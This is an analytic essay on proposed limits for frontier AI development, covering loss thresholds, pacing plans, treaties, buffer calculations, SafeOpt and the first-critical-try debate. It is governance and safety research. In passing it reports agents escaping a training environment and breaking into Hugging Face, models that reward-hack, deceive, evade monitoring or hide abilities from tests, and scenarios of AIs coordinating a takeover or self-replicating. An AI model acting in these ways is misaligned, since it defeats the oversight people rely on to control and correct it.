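They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also give no timetable. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits in his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*.

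That is a fair description of the plan so far, because nobody can break a limit that has no number, but it may be too harsh as a judgement. OpenAI staff said they were not yet making a specific proposal, and rivals might have been less willing to sign a rule that one company had already finished. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want an agreement. When an agent got out of a training environment, the company responded in September by pausing both the training and the testing of its strongest models, which it says had "a real competitive cost".

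### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the values, because each company calculates its loss with its own code. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he gives three reasons why it makes a poor limit on its own.

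First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, they could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

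In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress in that time came from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason before they answer. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Some of the flat stretch may be an artefact, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that time and admits that its test set is small.

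Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned about this problem in law. He pointed out that governments were writing rules that assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, while companies were turning to other methods. The suggestion that pretraining might be hitting a wall has not held up, but a rule that measures only one stage of training can still miss capability gains from other methods.

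Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its model's loss without changing what the model can do, such as by changing the training mix or the test format. Even honest companies can get different losses for equally good predictions. Suppose two companies' models each predict the same passage with a total loss of 130. One model divides the passage into 130 tokens, for an average loss of 1.00 per token, and the other divides it into 170, for an average of 0.76. A limit of 0.80 would stop only the second company. According to Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Anthropic resembles the second company because it uses many more tokens per word. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were not hard.

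Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. The model could be extremely capable and still satisfy any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data. They might also have to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

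The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to get a high score in ways its makers did not want. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. A limit meant to gain time for alignment research could therefore make models harder to align.

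A limit on pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from later training. How serious this gap is depends on how far companies can get without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They consider the proposal incomplete but not harmful, and still favour it because it would slow progress somewhat and give developers a standard to improve.

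Kaplan wants to combine several measures:

- a model's overall capability after all its training;
- its ability to evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

He also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic separately suggests tracking how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power.

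These measures track danger more directly than loss does, but each has problems. A model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability in a test, and METR could not tell from a capability index whether Anthropic's progress had exactly doubled. Developers would also have to decide whether they must stop after crossing any one limit, or whether a good result on one measure can offset a bad result on another. Using loss as an early warning and the other measures as limits would probably be better than relying on either alone.

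### Amodei's plan to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had started this debate in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the models that broke into Hugging Face had behaved in a way that could have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

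Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

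In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does the same, and pace the most advanced development more generally. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

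A speed limit delays dangerous models but doesn't require anyone to be ready for them. Suppose models score 160 on some index, gain 20 points a year and become dangerous at 200. Halving the speed would give researchers four years instead of two, but the models would still reach 200. A ceiling at 180 would hold until developers met the agreed condition, even if that took ten years. Amodei's plan is partly a ceiling as well, since he wants evaluators to confirm that companies have taken adequate time to make their models safe.

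He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can act as agents and deceive people, so researchers can study the problem directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This argument for learning below a limit depends on today's models being similar enough to later ones.

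In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects that the plan leaves the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also expects evaluators to be outmatched or to take jobs at the companies they watch, which pay far more. Amodei's November outline answers part of this by asking for legislation. Until a legislature passes it, evaluators can publish criticism but can't stop a training run.

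### A treaty and a ban

Two other proposals rely on governments instead of voluntary agreement. In late 2024, campaigners proposed a conditional AI safety treaty, which would include at least the United States and China. If government AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control, signatories would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders. AI for a single task, such as climate modelling, could continue. A company could also keep developing general AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a set level. The campaigners suggested 0.002 per cent a year.

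That figure, which comes from nuclear safety, is one chance in 50,000 a year. If five companies each ran at that risk for ten years, the chance of losing control would be about 0.1 per cent. But no company could show from experience that it met the standard, because a regulator who wanted 95 per cent confidence would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure. The company would have to rely on a theoretical argument about how its system works, and nobody can yet make such an argument for a large AI model.

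Critics of the treaty asked whether countries that had raced to develop AI until it was almost dangerous could stop there. The halt begins only when someone recognises that AI is close to escaping control, so the treaty needs a large safety margin and tests that work on models that may be hiding their abilities.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would apply without such a finding. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill covers systems people already use. If so, the bill leaves no buffer between systems in ordinary use and the limit,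 and Congress would have to decide what to do with existing models. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

The table compares the six proposals.

| Proposal | What it limits | What raises or lifts the limit | What a competitor outside it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss, with other measurements | A milestone in understanding and monitoring models | Train past the limit and overtake those who signed |
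| Altman and Brockman | Superintelligence relative to people | Better safeguards, or growth in human abilities | Refuse to join, with no stated penalty |
| Kaplan | Capability, evasion of monitoring and AI-driven research speed | Adequate human oversight of AI that improves itself | Keep its data private and continue |
| Amodei | The rate of progress, especially through self-improvement | Evidence that safety work has kept up | Continue from a country without the law, though export controls might slow it |
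| Conditional treaty | Training that comes close to loss of control | Proof to a regulator that the risk is very small | Train in a country that has not signed |
| Proposed US ban | Superintelligence and its listed precursors | A new act of Congress | Train outside the United States |

### Objections to any cap

One objection is that a ceiling would delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, a ceiling that delays these cures by a year will lead to many deaths. Altman and Brockman also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. The usual reply is that a temporary ceiling only postpones the benefits, while a catastrophe could prevent them permanently.

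That reply assumes the ceiling will eventually rise. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If nobody can meet the condition for raising the ceiling, it is in practice a ban. People who fear lost benefits may see this as a reason to reject the ceiling, but being unable to show that a more capable model is safe is also a reason not to build it. The choice depends on how likely and how severe a person thinks the catastrophe would be.

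A ceiling can also lead to rapid progress later. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year, and companies keep improving them under a one-year cap. When the cap ends, they can immediately get three times as much from the same computers. A company that breaks the agreement early, or an outsider who steals the methods, can make the same jump. Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes a cap harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would raise the limit gradually and also restrict research into better pretraining methods.

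Some critics would prefer to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of such work that would leave companies free to use the rest of their computing power for safety research. Doubtful cases would generally count as capabilities work, so companies would gain little by relabelling that work as safety research. Enforcing the limit would not require knowing how capable a model is. But companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so the limit would have to fall over time to have the same effect.

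All these plans need someone to check compliance. An evaluator can measure the loss of a model that a company hands over, but also has to find out whether the company is training another one. Rivals who are deciding whether to keep a promise may want to see the evaluator's evidence, but Anthropic removed that kind of information from METR's public report.

Checking compliance is harder still between countries. CCAMLR can add up the catches of a small krill fleet, but two governments that distrust each other would have to let inspectors into data centres they regard as vital to national security. The treaty's campaigners argue that signatories will want to verify that the others are complying, but that may not persuade a government to open its own data centres.

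## What the cases share, and when learning inside a limit is safe

A limit can be easy to check and still give little protection. The British red light for fracking was a single number, and Cuadrilla obeyed it, but larger earthquakes followed. The table compares the main cases using the six questions from the background. The limit in each row is the point at which somebody has to stop, cut back or take further precautions.

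| Case | What people measure | Limit and buffer | If data are missing | Who may move the limit | Who stops the activity | What happened at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic krill | Tonnes caught | 620,000 tonnes a season, about 1% of the estimated stock | Very low catches in new fisheries | All CCAMLR members together | CCAMLR | The fishery closed, 0.8% over in 2025 |
| Peter Lake | Fluctuations in algal readings | A set rise compared with Paul Lake; distance to a bloom unknown | No known rule | The research team | The research team | Algae declined after the halt |
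| Preston New Road | Earthquake magnitude | 0.5; the largest earthquake was 2.9 | Pumping continues unless instruments detect a tremor | British authorities | The company, then the regulator | Pumping resumed and larger earthquakes followed |
| Waitata salmon farm | Feed, seabed and water quality | 6,000 tonnes of feed a year, in steps from 3,000 | No farm until the council approves the baseline | The council, for each step up to the ceiling | The company, under the council's supervision | No known test yet |
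| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Speed of AI progress | Twice the expected rate; no stated buffer | Usually no duty to delay | Anthropic | Anthropic | More reporting and review; work continued |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Cyber abilities | "Critical", with no number | OpenAI restricted Astra while in doubt | OpenAI | OpenAI | Some work stopped for weeks |
| Proposed limit on loss | Pretraining loss | Not yet chosen | Not yet agreed | Developers together | Each developer | Not in force |

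### Limits on causes and limits on signs

A catch limit applies to a cause of harm, something that people add to a system or take from it. Feed is another cause, and so is a model's pretraining loss, which engineers lower to make the model more capable. A red light applies to a sign of danger, an earthquake that shows how the rock is responding. The capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI also apply to signs, because testers look for a dangerous ability after training has produced it.

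People can usually stop close to a limit on a cause, because they control the cause directly. The krill fleet overshot its catch limit by less than 1 per cent. Cuadrilla's red light was a limit on an effect, the magnitude of earthquakes. The company controlled its pumps but not the fault, and the largest earthquake was 2.4 magnitude units above the red light.

But a limit on a cause is only as reliable as the theory that connects the cause to the harm. Nobody has shown that penguins are safe when boats take 620,000 tonnes of krill, and nobody knows which abilities AI models gain at which level of loss. A limit on loss would also miss the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan pointed out.

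A warning sign is closer to the harm, so it depends less on theory. However, it appears late and sometimes does not appear at all, as in two of Verdon and Bommer's fracking cases. AI adds another problem because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

The salmon farm at Waitata has both kinds of limit. Its feed ceiling applies to a cause. According to the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2014), scientists also rate enrichment on a seven-stage scale from pristine to severe, and the permit allows more feed below the ceiling only if the latest results are not significantly worse than the previous year's. An AI version would cap training and also require good test results before each increase. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss could be one part of such an arrangement.

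### When data are missing

In fisheries, a cautious manager responds to missing data by allowing less fishing, as CCAMLR does in exploratory fisheries. Under traffic-light rules, missing data instead allows more pumping, because the operator may continue until instruments detect a large enough earthquake. An ordinary if-then commitment works like a traffic-light rule. If a company has to add safeguards only after its tests find a dangerous capability, weak tests let it continue for longer without them.

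A company can reverse this by adding safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out the capability. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 160 on an invented scale. The table shows the test result at which each rule would take effect.

| Possible test error | Result that proves danger | Result that cannot rule out danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points either way | 165 | 155 |
| 15 points either way | 175 | 145 |

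If a company has to act only once there is proof, worse tests let it go further. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the same company has to act earlier, but it can go further if it improves its tests, much as better surveys raised the allowed catch under the whaling commission's procedure. The "cannot rule out" rule therefore makes an if-then commitment work much more like a catch ceiling.

Anthropic followed such a rule with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did with Astra. On 18 August OpenAI still described its evidence about Astra as preliminary. If it had waited for the Critical rating on 1 September, the tighter controls would have started 25 days later.

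An if-then commitment only partly resembles a catch ceiling. When the krill fleet reaches its limit, fishing ends for the season, whereas an AI company may continue once it has the safeguards. The company also decides how much doubt is enough to trigger the commitment. Because testers can never completely rule out an ability, the commitment would apply to every model if read literally, or whenever the company chose if read loosely. ICES avoids this problem by stating the risk it accepts, about 5 per cent, but OpenAI's definition of Critical contains no such figure.

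### Whether the party that profits may move the limit

Norway and China can't raise the krill limit without the other members of CCAMLR, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can each rewrite their own thresholds.

There is a good argument for letting companies do this. They see new evidence about their models first, and a threshold that looked sensible in 2023 may be wrong by 2026. Requiring everyone to agree can also keep a crude rule in place, as with the krill trigger, or end a useful one, as with the subarea caps.

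Under a one-way rule, a company could tighten its limit immediately but would need an outsider's approval to loosen it. This would avoid the worst problems of both arrangements. The salmon permits come close to this, since King Salmon has to cut feed after a breach but only the council can allow more feed. At Anthropic and OpenAI, outside evaluators can criticise a looser threshold but can't block it.

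### How large the buffer has to be

Wherever the limit is, it has to leave room for everything that can go wrong between the last safe reading and the end of the danger. In general:

limit + measurement error + growth before the halt takes effect + growth after the halt ≤ dangerous level

Return to the invented scale, on which anything above 160 is dangerous. Suppose a test can read 5 points too low, capability grows by 2 points a month, and a halt takes two months to arrange. People then find better ways to use the halted model, which adds 3 points. The limit can be at most:

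160 − 5 − (2 × 2) − 3 = 148

If growth doubles to 4 points a month, the limit falls from 148 to 144, leaving much less time to learn before the model reaches it. A company whose model is at 140 has one month instead of four. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before therefore affects both where a safe limit should be set and how much time there is for research below it.

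The delay also has to include the time since the last test. If the company tests every three months, a model could cross the limit just after one test and keep growing until the next. The total delay could then be five months instead of two, and at the original pace the limit would have to be 142.

The size of each term depends on the activity. Most of the krill fleet's overshoot comes from slow reporting, while most of fracking's may come after the pumps stop. With a halted AI model, later growth could come from users who give it new tools or from a thief who trains it further.

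The dangerous level is often the least certain figure. If experts think danger could begin between 140 and 180, a cautious regulator would use the lower end, 140, as Steffen and colleagues did for planetary boundaries. The limit would then be 128. If the best model is already at 135, the calculation requires an immediate halt. People who object to that result have to explain why they think danger begins at a higher level, or openly accept a larger risk.

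### SafeOpt, a formal version of the idea

The buffer calculation works only if someone knows how fast danger can grow. Machine learning researchers have studied the same requirement more exactly. Suppose an engineer wants the best setting for a machine, but each trial is expensive and some settings would damage the machine. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to predict how each setting will perform, updates the model after every trial, and uses the new predictions to choose the next setting. Safe Bayesian optimisation also has to avoid harmful settings during the search.

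Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced a popular method called SafeOpt. It needs at least one setting that people already know to be safe, and a bound on how fast harm can change between settings. A new setting counts as safe if:

highest plausible harm at a tested setting + maximum slope × distance to the new setting ≤ harm limit

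(The paper uses a reward that must stay above a minimum, which is the same rule turned upside down.)

Suppose the engineer measures the harm at setting 3 as 4, give or take 1. The harm limit is 10, and harm can rise by at most 2 for each unit of the setting. The harm at setting 3 could be as high as 5, which is 5 below the limit. Harm can't rise by that much unless the setting moves by at least 2.5, so the rule certifies settings up to 5.5.

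The engineer can then test 5.5. If the harm there is 6, give or take 1, the safe range extends to 7. If the harm is 9, give or take 1, the range does not extend. The permitted steps therefore shrink as harm approaches the limit. The feed limit at Waitata also rises as results come in, but its permitted steps stay the same size.

Within the certified range, SafeOpt identifies the settings that might be best or might extend the range, and tries the one whose prediction is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues tested it on data from electrical stimulation of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting is often painful. SafeOpt explored a large part of the range it could safely reach and very rarely tried a setting below the required standard. A search method without the safety rule tried one fairly quickly.

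Because SafeOpt stays within the harm limit, it may never find the best setting. If harm is too high everywhere between settings 8 and 11, the search can't cross the gap, even if setting 12 is excellent. The ferry captain in the earlier example has the same problem with a shoal that might be passable.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

SafeOpt's protection depends on the maximum slope being right. Suppose harm jumps from 8 to 30 at setting 5. The measurement at setting 3 is the same as before, so the rule still certifies 5.5 as safe, and the engineer who tries that setting causes three times the permitted harm. More measurements at setting 3 would not help, because they would only confirm that the harm there is about 4.

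SafeOpt also assumes that each trial leaves the system unchanged. An engineer who gets a bad result at 5.5 can return to setting 3 and find the harm back at 4. Faults under pressure and lakes that have accumulated phosphorus do not return to their earlier state like this. Sui and colleagues mention earlier research on systems that do change, which allowed only actions from which the system could recover. They note that such a safe plan does not always exist.

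Engineers have also weakened the method in practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that every version they knew of replaced the proper error range with a rule of thumb, which removed the mathematical guarantee. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with each of three error ranges on one simulated problem.

| Error range | Runs that broke the safety limit |
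|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| Proper calculation, wrong assumption about smoothness | 1,338 |
| Proper calculation, correct assumption about smoothness | 0 |

The proper calculation was supposed to limit failures to at most 1 per cent of runs. With the wrong assumption about smoothness, meaning how sharply results can vary between settings, 13 per cent of runs failed. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers have no practical way to work out the smoothness figure in advance. Engineers can't find it by trial and error either, because the safety limit applies from the first trial.

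In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) propose an alternative that relies for safety only on a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error, as in the worked example. They suggest that engineers could get the slope from physics or detailed simulations. AI developers have no comparable source for how fast danger rises with capability. They could assume a very steep slope, but that might leave almost no room to learn. In the example, assuming a maximum slope of 10 instead of 2 would certify settings only up to 3.5.

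Other researchers have weakened some of these assumptions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the smoothness figure from data and still proves a safety guarantee. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, allow for measurement errors that are occasionally very large or differ between settings, but still need a known smoothness figure. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) deals with cases where people never observe the true harm and have to estimate it. These cases are closer to AI testing, where a harmless task often has to stand in for a dangerous one.

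*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for jumps in the harm curve. The method generates many possible curves that fit the measurements, including curves with jumps, and treats a setting as safe only if it is safe on all of them. In a trial on a real pendulum, where the harm curve had no jumps, the method improved the controller over 20 rounds and never broke a safety limit.

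That result is better than the guarantee behind it, which allowed up to a 10 per cent chance of failure in each round. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 rounds could be as high as 88 per cent. The method also accounts only for jumps that someone has included in the model, and Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future work. An AI developer worried about an unknown jump in capability would have to describe it well enough to simulate it.

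*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that shortcuts often invalidate the guarantees but may still make a search behave cautiously. Similarly, most AI commitments can make a company more careful, but nobody can calculate how much protection they give.

### The New Zealand test applied to AI

The salmon judgment requires less than a mathematical proof, so it may be a fairer standard for AI companies. Its first requirement is an adequate evidential foundation before the activity starts.

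AI companies have a respectable case for learning inside a limit when testers understand the danger, as with cyberattacks, where AISI's results matched OpenAI's ratings. The Supreme Court of New Zealand also cites an earlier decision under which applicants need not research every hypothesis before they apply. The case is much weaker for loss of control. AI developers have nothing like King Salmon's conservative model to predict whether people will keep control of a much more capable system, and experts disagree sharply about the risk.

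If there is enough evidence to consider adaptive management at all, the four practical requirements come next.

**Good baseline information.** Developers have detailed records of their earlier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves. But Anthropic's AI research threshold compares progress with the rate the company would otherwise expect, and nobody can observe that rate. King Salmon could collect its baseline data late because it could not build until it had them. AI development is already under way, and the more research AI does, the harder it becomes to estimate how fast people would have progressed without it.

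**Effective monitoring with appropriate indicators.** OpenAI monitors its models' internal activity, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now host outside evaluators. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. AI evaluators may be as expert as the review panel at Waitata, but AI companies don't need approval from an outside body like the council before taking the next step. The evaluators' indicators may also become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

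**One condition for learning safely inside a limit is that thresholds lead to action before the damage becomes too great.** Anthropic and OpenAI partly meet this condition. Anthropic's safeguards were ready for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's Critical threshold covers development as well as release. But Astra probably had its dangerous abilities before OpenAI noticed them, and Anthropic's AI research threshold leads mainly to more reporting. Vaguely worded thresholds may still work, since the salmon board also began with objectives in words. But a New Zealand court has said that objectives for adaptive management must be "reasonably certain and enforceable", and an outsider would struggle to enforce OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk.

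**Staged release helps people remedy harm before it becomes irreversible.** In an earlier New Zealand case, a company wanted a large mussel farm in a prime habitat of Hector's dolphins. After a two-year survey and monitoring programme, the court allowed only a small farm, so that any harm would be limited and quickly reversible. An AI company can similarly offer a model to a few customers and withdraw it if something goes wrong. But a pause works only while the company still controls the model, and nobody can recall stolen weights.

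A court would then weigh these answers against the seriousness of the harm and the importance of the activity. AI's possible benefits to medicine would count in its favour, as jobs and income did for the salmon farms. A Canadian court praised adaptive management for countering the "potentially paralysing effects" of precaution on useful projects. An Australian court was stricter in a case about logging and endangered species, requiring the threat to be negligible before adaptive management was an option. The New Zealand judges thought this might have reflected the facts of that case.

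The most relevant guide to catastrophic risk is the New Zealand judges' example of an endangered species, where even a small remaining risk may be too much. By that reasoning, a company could probably justify releasing a model in stages if it had tested safeguards against the model's known dangers. But it could not justify training a model that people might be unable to control unless it already had good evidence that they would keep control. That evidence would have to come from weaker models.

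## Does a limit with learning inside it answer the first-critical-try objection?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, doubts that weaker models can supply that evidence. His 2022 list of dangers, *AGI Ruin*, is the best-known statement of the first-critical-try objection. He argues that people have to succeed at alignment the first time an AI is intelligent enough to be lethal, because a misaligned one would kill everyone and there would be no second attempt. He expects that researchers would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, so he does not think alignment is impossible.

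### The three premises

The objection combines three claims:

1. There is a level of capability at which a misaligned AI could kill everyone or take power from them permanently.
2. Nobody could undo that failure or learn from it.
3. Evidence that weaker AIs are safe may not hold for AIs above that level.

The second claim adds little to the first, because if an AI kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from the failure. The third claim is the most important. If safety evidence carried over reliably from weak models to stronger ones, developers could perfect their methods on the weak models, and the first critical try would be like the first passenger flight of a thoroughly tested aircraft.

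Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the third claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when an attempt to kill everyone would succeed. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, describes people testing whether their co-worker Bob would be a safe dictator of the country by making him the mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to predict an AI's behaviour in After from a theory of how AIs think, but the theory's first full test would come when failure was already fatal.

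*IABIED Book Review* (2026), named after the book's initials, describes a small real case in which an AI's behaviour in training did not carry over to new conditions. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing it at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got it. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" had led to identical behaviour in training, so the researchers could not tell from its success there which goal the AI had learned. Researchers can fix this in a game by moving the coin around during training. They can't safely do the same for takeover, because they would have to give an AI real opportunities to seize power and correct it afterwards.

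Yudkowsky also expects several problems to appear at once after a fast gain in capability. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people invented contraception once they were intelligent enough to develop advanced technology. This is a single example and differs from AI training in many ways, but he considers it the only case in which such a process has produced general intelligence.

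### What counts as a critical try

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that much of the objection also applies to harmless activities. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try on the assumption that it contains no deadly poison. If the assumption is wrong, the drinker won't learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. A try whose failure would be final is therefore alarming only if there is also some reason to think that failure is fairly likely.

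Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four types of this advantage.

| Type of advantage | When it exists | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
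| Coordination | A group of AI agents could take over together and is able to coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and deny them ways to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if many AIs sought it within a short time, even separately | Very difficult, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long time | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

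Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any single AI from ever being able to take over, and that they should try. A coordination advantage, where several AIs could take over if they worked together, is harder to avoid. The best defence against a superhuman AI hacker may be another superhuman AI, and if people need agents B, C and D to restrain agent A, the four together may be able to take over. The agents would still need a way to coordinate, and people could replace some of them with tools that have no goals of their own. Even so, Carlsmith thinks some group of AIs will probably gain such an advantage if development continues unabated.

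AIs that never communicate could still act at about the same time. A war or natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once, or one AI's visible attempt to gain power might prompt others to join in.

A capability ceiling for individual models mainly addresses the unilateral type. The other three also depend on how many AIs companies deploy and what jobs they give them. A model that is harmless in a laboratory may be dangerous when its copies run power grids and armies. A capability ceiling therefore needs matching limits on deployment, much as the krill trigger needed separate caps for each subarea.

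One commenter on Carlsmith's essay would widen the definition to include any new process that people can't or won't stop once it starts going badly. Under that definition, a critical try could come well before any AI was able to take over, for example if a company came to depend so heavily on AIs for research that it would not switch them off.

### Whether there is a dangerous level

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak disputes the first premise. He argues that no single level of intelligence makes a misaligned AI fatal, because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's present weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He thinks people could likewise survive a misaligned superintelligence if much more AI power were working to protect them.

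Commenters on his post gave two main answers. One is that AI could produce a century's worth of new technology in about five years, and the defenders would have to cope with every dangerous invention in time. A civilisation can't stop some threats with the technology it has, just as nobody could have stopped an approaching asteroid in 1825. The other is that AIs of similar design may share faults, so those meant to defend people could be misaligned too.

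Barak accepts that a lone superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, so his argument is a better objection to a fixed dangerous level than to the existence of danger. It also makes a ceiling harder to set, because the safe level would change as defences improved or weakened, just as a lake's safe phosphorus level changes with temperature.

### Gradual progress and smaller failures

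Many critics of the objection think gradual progress will give developers enough practice. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that there will be intermediate systems, including AIs that have begun to deceive people but are bad at it. Researchers could study these AIs before they had to deal with ones that deceive well.

Barak, in the discussion under his *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expects AIs to progress from doing an intern's work to doing a junior employee's, and then to managing teams of other AIs. If they develop hidden goals, he thinks people will see increasingly large failures long before one that could cause extinction. Companies might ignore these failures, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

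One reply is that even a gradual path leads from failures people can learn from to failures that kill the observer, and safety methods have to work along the whole path. Another commenter adds that gradual change can have an abrupt effect, because a quantity repeatedly multiplied by a factor slightly below one dies out, but grows without limit if that factor rises slightly above one.

Suppose 1,000 stolen copies of an AI are running on the internet. If each leaves an average of 0.99 new copies before somebody deletes it, about 7 copies remain after 500 rounds. If a small improvement in the AI raises the average to 1.01, the same 500 rounds end with about 145,000. People who had contained several earlier outbreaks might have concluded that their methods worked, although the AI was only just failing to spread.

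The example shows that an abrupt change is possible, but not that it is likely. As another participant points out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The new environment may resemble the old one in every way that matters. Critics answer that the ability to take over is an unusually important difference, because it gives a misaligned AI a new reason to act.

Recent events partly support Barak. OpenAI strengthened its containment after its models broke into Hugging Face, a failure far short of catastrophe, but another agent escaped from a training environment that September. Some critics fear that companies will fix each fault they see without fixing its cause, which would lower the measured failure rate and make alignment seem to be improving.

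Success with one generation of models also does not protect people from the next, because a method that aligns this year's model may fail on next year's. One commenter says developers "can only lose once in a repeated game".

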